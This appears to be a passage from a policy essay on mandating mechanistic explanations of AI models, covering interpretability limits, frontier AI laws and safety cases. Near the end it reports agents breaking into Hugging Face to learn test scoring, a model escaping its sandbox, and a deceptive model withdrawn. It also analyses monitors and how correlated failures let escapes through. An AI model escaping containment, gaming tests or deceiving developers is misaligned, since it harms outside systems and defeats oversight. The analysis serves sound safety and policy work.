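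If a regulator prescribed every step of the analysis, analysts would almost always agree, but their agreement would come from following the same instructions and would not be evidence that the explanation is right. Crash tests are useful because cars that do well in them tend to protect people on the road. Someone would have to show that a prescribed circuit method predicts something comparably useful. Prescribing the method would also give developers a fixed target to train against.

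Mahale suggests a different rule that wouldn't require the regulator to pick a method. The developer would list every defensible setting, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The developer would then run all the combinations and report how many supported the statement it filed, how many produced nothing, and how the results varied with things like circuit size. This would at least make it harder to hide an unfavourable result. But the developer would still draw up the list, and could pass more easily by filing a vague statement that every analyst would agree with, such as that the loan scorer "uses information about the applicant's finances".

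### Testing what an explanation predicts

Regulators may not need analysts to agree if they can test each explanation separately. Suppose the lender claims in its filing that suppressing a feature for foreign surnames turns refusals into approvals. A second analyst can repeat that experiment without accepting anything else in the filing. This weakens the original argument, since its first premise holds only if commissioning a second explanation is a regulator's only way to check the first.

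*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which reconciled the two explanations in the dispute over card shuffles, tests its own explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed minimum is low, and it can never exceed the network's true accuracy. So a regulator could rely on the result without trusting whoever wrote the explanation.

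For 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than trying every question. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. Proving such a guarantee is a much better way to settle a dispute than comparing faithfulness scores. But five cards can be shuffled in only 120 ways, giving 14,400 possible questions, and a computer can try them all. The method also left more than half of these tiny networks without a guarantee that strong.

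Experiments on a network's parts are better at ruling out wrong explanations than at establishing a right one. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that each passed a demanding test of this kind perfectly. Lin and Liu (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that "validation is not identification". Before blaming surnames, for example, an analyst has to assume that suppressing the surname feature didn't also disturb the network's information about addresses. Lin and Liu found no section setting out such assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined, and a second check of 30 papers found none either. They want researchers to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false.

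This approach is least useful when a filing reports no problem, because the second analyst then has no effect to reproduce. Whether she finds a problem herself may depend on the same choices that made Mahale's analyses differ.

### Agreeing on how to review

Other researchers want the field to develop auditing standards before regulators rely on its findings. Lan and colleagues propose a public website where researchers would post failed replications, partial results and criticisms that now get lost in chat servers and social media. These discussions would lead to guidelines, which might include testing a method on a network with random weights, where it ought to find nothing. Software would also trace which assumptions each claim depends on and warn readers if one turned out to be false.

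Lan and colleagues cite precedents such as a 2001 standard for what biologists should report about experiments on gene activity. Similar guidelines could list the defensible settings that Mahale's rule needs, so that developers wouldn't write the list themselves. But the website had no users when Lan and colleagues wrote, and they warn that nobody should trust the audit system until people have tried and refined it.

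*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals. Experts in the relevant field would define what counts as safe. Technical auditors would then find and validate the circuits involved, and translate them into terms the experts understand, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If the developer corrected a fault, the auditors would check that the correction lasted and did no other damage. The paper supports looking inside models, but it finds that current methods fail two of the eight requirements, because they can't find circuits automatically in large models or translate them faithfully with a measured level of coverage. A regulator would need both abilities before it could require such audits of large models.

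Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong. Under this test, two auditors could file different explanations and both pass. The regulator could give each explanation to a group of loan officers, along with some decisions it knew were mistaken, and count how many mistakes they caught compared with officers who had no explanation.

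## Whether an accurate explanation can be short enough to use

An explanation can help loan officers catch a model's mistakes only if they have time to read it. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability think any explanation of a large model that is short enough to read will leave out the cases that matter most. If they are right, better tools won't solve the problem, and regulators who mandate explanations that are both short and accurate would be requiring something impossible.

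### A terabyte and a paragraph

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that an explanation short enough for a person to use has to leave things out. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller program could presumably do the same job, and developers wouldn't need the terabytes. A short explanation will keep the main patterns and lose the rare cases, which are often where a system is dangerous.

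A lender might write, "The model refuses people who have both high debts and missed payments," and be right about 99% of applicants. That explanation wouldn't help anyone predict how the model will treat an unusual applicant, such as a 19-year-old who has just inherited a farm. It might even make their predictions worse. The commentary quotes Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who found that people who look for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook the exceptions.

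Geoffrey Hinton, who opposed compulsory explanations, said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. That is plausible for pedestrians, but people's failure to think of a rule doesn't prove that there isn't one. A network can learn a rule in training that researchers then work out by studying the network. Wang and colleagues partly did this for the way GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John".

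The size of the file also doesn't tell us how long the explanation must be. Much of what a language model stores is facts, and an explanation of how it looks up a state capital doesn't need to list all fifty. AI Frontiers itself reports that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, so some of the file must be redundant. But even if 99% of a terabyte were redundant, the remaining 10 gigabytes would be ten million times the size of a one-kilobyte paragraph.

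The claim about rare cases is stronger. Physicists can describe the pressure of a litre of air in one line, although it contains more than 10²² molecules, because the differences between molecules average out. A network's rare errors don't average out if somebody searches for them, as jailbreak writers do.

### Orders that nobody designed

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He compares neural networks to markets and biological evolution, which produce order through many small adjustments without anyone designing the result. Such processes keep whatever works, whether or not a person could understand it. Ball also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, which is that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them.

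Ball also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who has raised the possibility that most of a network's features are so rare that researchers may never find them. Ball concludes that regulations that require perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well", though he expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable.

His comparison doesn't rule out short, useful explanations. Economists can explain why a bad harvest raises the price of bread, even though nobody designed the market. A lender can see what its model decides on a single application by running it, so irreducibility matters mainly when a regulator wants to know what the model will do with all the applications nobody has tried.

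### What a proof can rule out

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the argument into mathematics. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the model f, so that it should return the same score for the same application. Its length, K(g), is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes g, which mathematicians call its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Its error is the difference between its outputs and the model's, which can be either the average over applications or the largest on any one. Two quantities then describe how hard f is to explain:

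ε(k) = the smallest error of any explanation with K(g) ≤ k

κ(δ) = the smallest k that allows an error of at most δ

Suppose a law requires an explanation no longer than k bits with an error no greater than δ. Nobody can comply for the model f if

k < κ(δ)

A small count shows how this can happen. Take a scorer that sees only four yes/no facts about each applicant. There are 16 possible kinds of applicant, and the scorer approves or refuses each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible scorers. Now limit explanations to seven bits. There are only 2⁸ − 1 = 255 strings that short, including the empty one, so at most 255 scorers can have an exact explanation. Allowing a few errors helps, because one explanation can then serve several similar scorers:

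| Kinds of applicant an explanation may get wrong | Scorers that one explanation can serve | Most that 255 explanations can serve | Share of all scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 255 | 0.4% |
| One | 17 | 4,335 | 6.6% |
| Two | 137 | 34,935 | 53% |

So even if the law tolerates errors on two kinds of applicant out of 16, nearly half of the possible scorers have no explanation that short. But training doesn't pick a scorer at random, so we can't infer from this count whether the lender's scorer is one of them. For example, one of the 65,536 possible scorers refuses anyone with both high debts and missed payments, and a sensible code would give that rule one of the short strings.

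Rao makes a stronger claim about yes/no functions chosen at random. He argues that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is wrong, because an explanation could list three quarters of the answers and use the most common remaining answer for all the other inputs, which would make it wrong on at most an eighth of inputs. Rao's calculation supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

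The main theorem is sound but weaker than it seems. It shows that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. That could be a single application out of 10²⁰, and the difference could be between a score of 0.5500 and one of 0.5501. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. That conclusion requires the error to become substantial as models grow more complex, which he asserts without proving.

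Kolmogorov complexity is also an odd measure of how hard something is to understand. A network can learn chess just by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the training method and the random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But reading that program wouldn't tell anyone why the network sacrificed a bishop.

Most importantly, the theorem concerns explanations that imitate the whole model, which neither a statement of reasons nor an account of one circuit does. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires enough transparency to interpret a system's output, and a lender can have that without a simplified copy of the system. This weakens Rao's suggestion that the article may contradict itself by requiring both transparency and accuracy.

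### Good answers to a complicated world

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit that also takes account of how well the AI performs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program could use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, how likely the AI is to give each possible output. Leaving out small terms, their result is

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right outputs

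"Surprise" measures, in bits, how low a probability the AI assigned to the right outputs, so a good AI has low surprise. The right-hand side is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. If the right outputs are complicated and the AI predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. Intuitively, a short explanation of a good AI would let us write down the outputs more briefly than is possible.

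This applies mainly to systems with long outputs, such as text or images. The loan scorer's decision is either "approve" or "refuse", which fits in one bit, so the inequality hardly limits how short its explanation can be. Suzuki and Wang also point out that an explanation has to be short for people to understand it, but a short one may still be baffling.

They conclude that regulators should assume explanations will never be completely faithful, and that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. A law requiring a complete, exact and readable account of a large language model would probably be impossible to obey, but it might be possible to comply with one that required an account of how the model treats missed payments.

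### The price of a shorter proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured a version of this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to check completely. They trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.9% of the time on average, and worked by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that got the most.

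The researchers used this explanation to prove that each network would be right at least a certain share of the time. Such a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Trying all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact answer but takes the most work:

| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
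| Use some of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle method takes about four million times less work and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof is much less useful, because it guarantees only that a network is right seven times in ten, while the real networks are almost always right. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee for the same amount of work. The main obstacle was small leftover signals that looked like noise. They did little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer, and this allowance grows quickly as a network gains parts. The networks in the study had one attention head each, while GPT-2 small has 144.

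Proof length here means the number of steps a computer has to check, and the explanation a person reads is still one sentence about attention and copying. So a regulator could, in principle, read the short explanation and leave a computer to check the proof, although nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

AI Frontiers also argues from past results, calling the returns on a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Some of its examples concern post-hoc methods, such as heat maps that barely changed when researchers replaced parts of a network with random numbers. Others directly concern mechanistic work, including the mixed results on Chinchilla. In another example, from 2021, researchers found a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but it responded to something else when they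 tested it on a different collection of sentences.

The most telling example comes from developers of one of these tools, the sparse autoencoder. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful. They used Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. Their examples included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous sentence. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

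The simple method used for comparison was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity. It scored 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't sort the training examples properly. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

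The team had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because it would ignore accidental patterns. It may have done worse because the autoencoder throws away information. A linear probe did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activity. Harmful intent also may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not have helped. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which reason mattered more.

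The autoencoder did help in one way, by showing that a feature for question marks separated the two kinds of training example, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues, which probably improved the linear probe too. They then cut back their work on autoencoders but kept using them for exploration.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study with similar results, also influenced that decision. It found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting misleading patterns in data. Two of its authors had also worked on the DeepMind test, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

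### The record since then

Later evidence supports the decision to cut back. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a network's activity fairly well from the wrong concepts, and a regulator who checked only how well it did so wouldn't notice the mistake.

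In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described near-complete reverse-engineering of models as still "far out of reach", but it also listed successes that needed only partial understanding. In its main example, which Nanda also cites, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. They needed only the difference in internal activity between two prompts, and autoencoders did no better. With that awareness suppressed, the model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

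"Roughly nonexistent" is therefore too harsh a verdict on looking inside models, though it is closer to the truth about complete explanations.

### The answer to one question

An explanation of part of the model may be enough for a regulator. Suppose it wants to know whether the lender's small scorer uses the applicant's sex, which is one of the 20 inputs. That input enters the network through 100 of its 12,100 weights, one for each unit in the first layer. If all 100 are zero, changing the recorded sex cannot change the score. This explanation is one sentence long and holds for every possible application, however complicated the rest of the network is.

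The formal work leaves open the possibility that an accurate explanation can be short enough to use. Rao recommends setting requirements for particular purposes, each with its own range of inputs and tolerance for error, because an explanation that covers less can be shorter. A refused applicant needs an explanation of cases like hers, while a regulator checking for discrimination needs one that covers everyone but only for a few attributes.

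If the 100 weights through which sex enters the scorer aren't zero, a single pair of applications that differ only in sex and get different scores shows that the scorer uses sex. It is harder to show reliably that a model doesn't use sex, especially if the lender has switched to a language model that reads covering letters. An applicant's first name, old school or mention of maternity leave may reveal her sex, and nobody can identify a hundred weights through which that information enters the model. "The model doesn't use sex" is still a short answer, but the evidence has to cover all those routes, and auditors are most likely to miss the rare ones. The argument about rare cases therefore still applies to the evidence, even when the short answer leaves nothing out.

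How much an incomplete explanation matters depends on what other evidence the regulator has. In a July 2025 discussion with Neel Nanda, Rob Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as being that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Such partial knowledge would be a good way to find models that use a person's sex in their decisions, but a poor basis for certifying that a model never does.

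### Reading activity without tracing the parts

The critics at AI Frontiers don't want regulators to rely on outward behaviour alone. They prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns across many units at once without trying to work out what each unit or circuit does. They compare it to how meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule.

In a simple version, researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell it to be honest or to lie. They record the activity in one layer, h, and subtract the average for lying from the average for honesty:

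v = average h when honest − average h when lying

If the layer had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for honesty and (1, 2) for lying, so v = (2, −1). To read a new answer, the researchers multiply its activity by v, number by number, and add up the results. The honest average scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the lying average scores 0. A new answer with activity (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks more like honesty. They can also add v to the activity while the model is running to push it towards honesty, or subtract v to push it towards lying. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method for awareness of being tested.

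According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, researchers have used representation engineering to make models forget dangerous knowledge, behave more honestly and resist attacks. The commentary's author took part in some of this work and so has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering, circuit tracing and the linear probe that beat DeepMind's autoencoders all need access to a model's internal activity. The critics therefore object to explaining a model part by part, but not to regulators examining its internals.

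The argument about size also applies to their own method, representation engineering. In a real model, the direction v contains a few thousand numbers, so it too leaves out nearly everything in a file of terabytes, including most of the rare cases. A direction that separates honesty from lying in ordinary conversations may fail on an unusual kind of lie. Researchers can also look only for concepts they have thought of. If a short explanation had to be complete to be useful, both representation engineering and circuits would fail.

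## Product-safety rules for the most capable AI models

Lawmakers have begun to regulate *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so far mostly through the product-safety approach. Developers must test for severe risks, publish documents about the results and report serious incidents. Neither these laws nor the rival plans Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026 clearly require developers to explain how their models work inside, though some would let outsiders look inside them.

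### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model falls in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft, report serious incidents and evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests.

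The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on its evaluations. The report must justify accepting the remaining risks and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The code also tells testers to guard against models that deliberately do badly on tests. It doesn't commit signatories to explaining a model's mechanism.

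The Act itself comes closer to requiring mechanistic explanations. Annex XI, which lists the documentation required for general-purpose models, repeats the phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" from the rules for high-risk systems. The phrase is harder to dismiss here because the same annex also asks for the number of parameters, which can only mean weights. But the annex adds "as applicable", and nobody could describe the relevance of each of several hundred billion weights.

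Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model using "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is probably broad enough to cover the model's weights and internal activity, though the developer doesn't have to understand them first.

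### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. Evidence from inside the model might help establish deception, but the law doesn't require any.

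Developers largely choose their own methods. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by what they can do. OpenAI uses a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both California and the EU.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, and OpenAI says they share common requirements. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI mentions a duty to explain a model's internals.

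Product-safety rules for the most capable AI models are unlikely to require mechanistic explanations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. Companies publish risk assessments and test results but little evidence from inside their models, so a law that copies current practice won't require much of it.

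### Anthropic's aviation-style proposal

Anthropic supported these laws, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought they were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure.

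He based his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, and companies would have to report incidents promptly.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

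The framework offers several options for blocking a release. Under one, an agency could block a release only for listed violations, and might have to go to court to do so. These violations include the evaluator finding a significant risk of catastrophe, or lacking the time or access for a proper evaluation.

Internal evidence is most likely to enter the framework through that second violation. The framework guarantees evaluators access to a developer's most capable models but doesn't specify whether this includes their weights and internal activity. An evaluator who thought it couldn't determine from conversation alone whether a model was deceptive could report insufficient access, and the agency could then act. Apollo Research might have had grounds for such a complaint after its three days with GPT-6 Astra proved inconclusive.

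Amodei's proposal includes a power like the FAA's to ground aircraft, but not the FAA's requirement that engineers be able to trace software line by line. The proposal is closer to drug approval, since a model could pass on its test results alone.

### An evaluator without a veto

OpenAI had published its own plan for federal law eight days earlier. It too would require government evaluation before release, carried out by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She pointed out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only if CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

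Developers would also have to "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed". A developer could explain that decision without describing any of the model's circuits. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed the safety requirements, including its own framework. Khan objects that the audit wouldn't show whether the developer's public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

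Her most serious criticism is that if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal rules were ready, there might be several years with no working rules. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. But there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and the plan leaves CAISI to work out these methods later with the companies.

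This difficulty also affects Anthropic's plan, because two of its four risk areas are the hardest to measure. A mandate to explain mechanisms has no accepted measure of success either, but supporters of product-safety rules can't claim they already have one for every risk that matters.

Who employs the evaluators matters too. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, accepts that private firms might eventually do most of the checking, but only if the government approves them and keeps the authority to act when they fail.

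### How a safety case works

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for an earlier check, in the form of structured safety documents written before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases like those that UN rules will require for automated cars.

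Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases, while the debate about applying them to frontier AI is still new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can treat the model as a black box if the evidence is good enough.

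Take an invented developer that wants to go on training a model to write software. The main claim is that the model won't damage outside computers during training. It rests on three narrower claims, one of which concerns the *sandbox*, the sealed-off computers on which the model practises:

| Claim | Evidence from outside the model | Where internal evidence could enter |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to reach outside computers | 3,000 realistic tasks without an attempt | Repeat the tasks while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested |
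| If it tries, the sandbox nearly always stops it | Experts and other models attack the sandbox | Not needed |
| If it gets out, staff stop it in time | Drills with planted escapes | A probe that watches the model's activity for signs of an attempt |

By the 3/n formula, the 3,000 clean tasks rule out a rate above about one attempt per 1,000 tasks. Suppose the sandbox stops 99% of attempts and the monitors catch 95% of the rest. A million tasks could then include up to 1,000 attempts, of which ten would escape the sandbox and an average of 0.5 would also get past the monitors. But if the attempts sophisticated enough to escape the sandbox are also the ones the monitors miss, all ten would succeed. A reviewer should therefore question whether the safeguards fail independently, which the developer may have assumed without noticing.

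OpenAI's guidelines include a way to raise such objections. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, reports that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review it, and each can veto the training. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence.

The technical requirements mostly concern behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. This would give a causal explanation of the behaviour in terms of the model's training, but not necessarily in terms of its internal parts.

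OpenAI already uses internal evidence for the third claim in the table. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" that check a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Like the probes that Nanda favours, these classifiers flag suspicious activity without explaining the model.

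OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they're hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. A safety case for last year's model may therefore be poor evidence that this year's model is safe.

### Whether AI can be approved like a drug

Carpenter and Ezell, who study approval regulation, doubted in 2024 that it would suit frontier models. They thought drug approval works because of conditions that AI doesn't yet meet.

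A regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, so reports from thousands of patients all concern the same product. But a customer can retrain a language model or connect it to new software, and either may change what it can do. It isn't clear when the result counts as a new product, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

A list of AI's possible harms is also more likely to be incomplete than a drug regulator's list. Carpenter and Ezell warn that people tend to treat the worst harm so far as the worst possible. Hiring experts to attack a model helps, but they mostly try what they can imagine. Financial regulators made that mistake before 2008, when their stress tests of lenders didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

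Regulators would also need staff to check compliance. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but there was no comparable workforce for frontier AI. Even the FDA struggles to enforce the conditions it attaches to approvals. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

A failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but someone might steal or misuse an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether developers should need approval before training as well as before sale. Their question now looks far-sighted, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still testing or training their models.

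Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out an approval system for AI. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop, and began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them only after they were on sale. Regulators could learn what to measure by starting with lighter rules for AI, though catastrophic harm might come before they had learned enough. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest combining behavioural tests with other evidence, including interpretability, but in 2024 they considered interpretability's value for large models an open question.

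These doubts only weakly support an explanation mandate, because a regulator would still have to decide which modified versions need a new explanation and have people able to check it.

### What a licence would cost

Critics of licensing worry that it will slow useful products and protect the companies that can afford it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address these concerns by exempting small companies. But Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier.

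Amodei accepts that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits, and that regulators often lack the information to weigh costs against risks. In the same essay, he complains that drugs take seven or eight years to be approved. Frontier developers now plan releases weeks apart, so even a one-year review would end after the developer had replaced the model several times. A review of a few days would cause little delay, but it might be no more conclusive than Apollo's work on Astra.

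The objection is stronger against an explanation mandate. A company can estimate how long a set of tests will take, but nobody knows when researchers will be able to explain a large language model. The mandate would in effect ban anything too complicated to explain, for an unknown length of time. People who would welcome that should defend the mandate as a ban.

### When models under test reached real systems

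In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already made it public.

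A similar but smaller incident happened on 20 September, when a model in training used an error in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Other companies' models have also attacked real systems.

People could read these incidents as proof that developers don't understand what they are building. If OpenAI had known that its agents would attack another company to learn how a test was scored, it would presumably have built a stronger sandbox.

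But there were more practical ways to find this out than a mechanistic explanation. Circuit tracing explains the choice of a word or two, whereas the attack took many steps by hundreds of agents exchanging messages. Even a perfect account of each agent's network might not have been enough to predict what the agents would do together. METR worked out their apparent aim from their actions, messages and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute later elicited similar attacks from Astra in a simulation, without using a circuit diagram.

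Poor containment and monitoring explain the damage more directly. In both OpenAI incidents, a model escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and in July nobody at the company noticed in time. The fixes were ones a security engineer would recommend for any untrusted program. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes training without live internet access, several layers of isolation, and monitoring of all internal uses that involve tools. IT之家 adds that a new control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

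Ordinary testing also had a success in September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes press reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI did not need a mechanistic explanation of this behaviour before withdrawing the model. But no American regulator could have forced the withdrawal if the company had chosen to release it.

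The better argument for looking inside models is that it could help catch the next incident early. OpenAI now accepts that it can't rely on a sandbox alone and also needs monitors, which partly depend on reading what a model writes while it reasons. Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If that continues, internal activity may be one of the few remaining sources of early warning. That is a good reason to require monitoring of internal activity, which can be done without explaining it.

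### The proposals of late November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already called in September for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. His sequel on 30 November proposed five principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". But none of the five, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them, is a duty to explain what is there:

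- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access"
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further

The embedded evaluators might be most useful for examining a model's internals. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could presumably run the same probes and trace the same circuits, and could check the company's claims about its model without waiting for the company to write an explanation.

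Congress might not adopt any of these proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but the White House may still resist. Other critics want much stricter rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for future ones.

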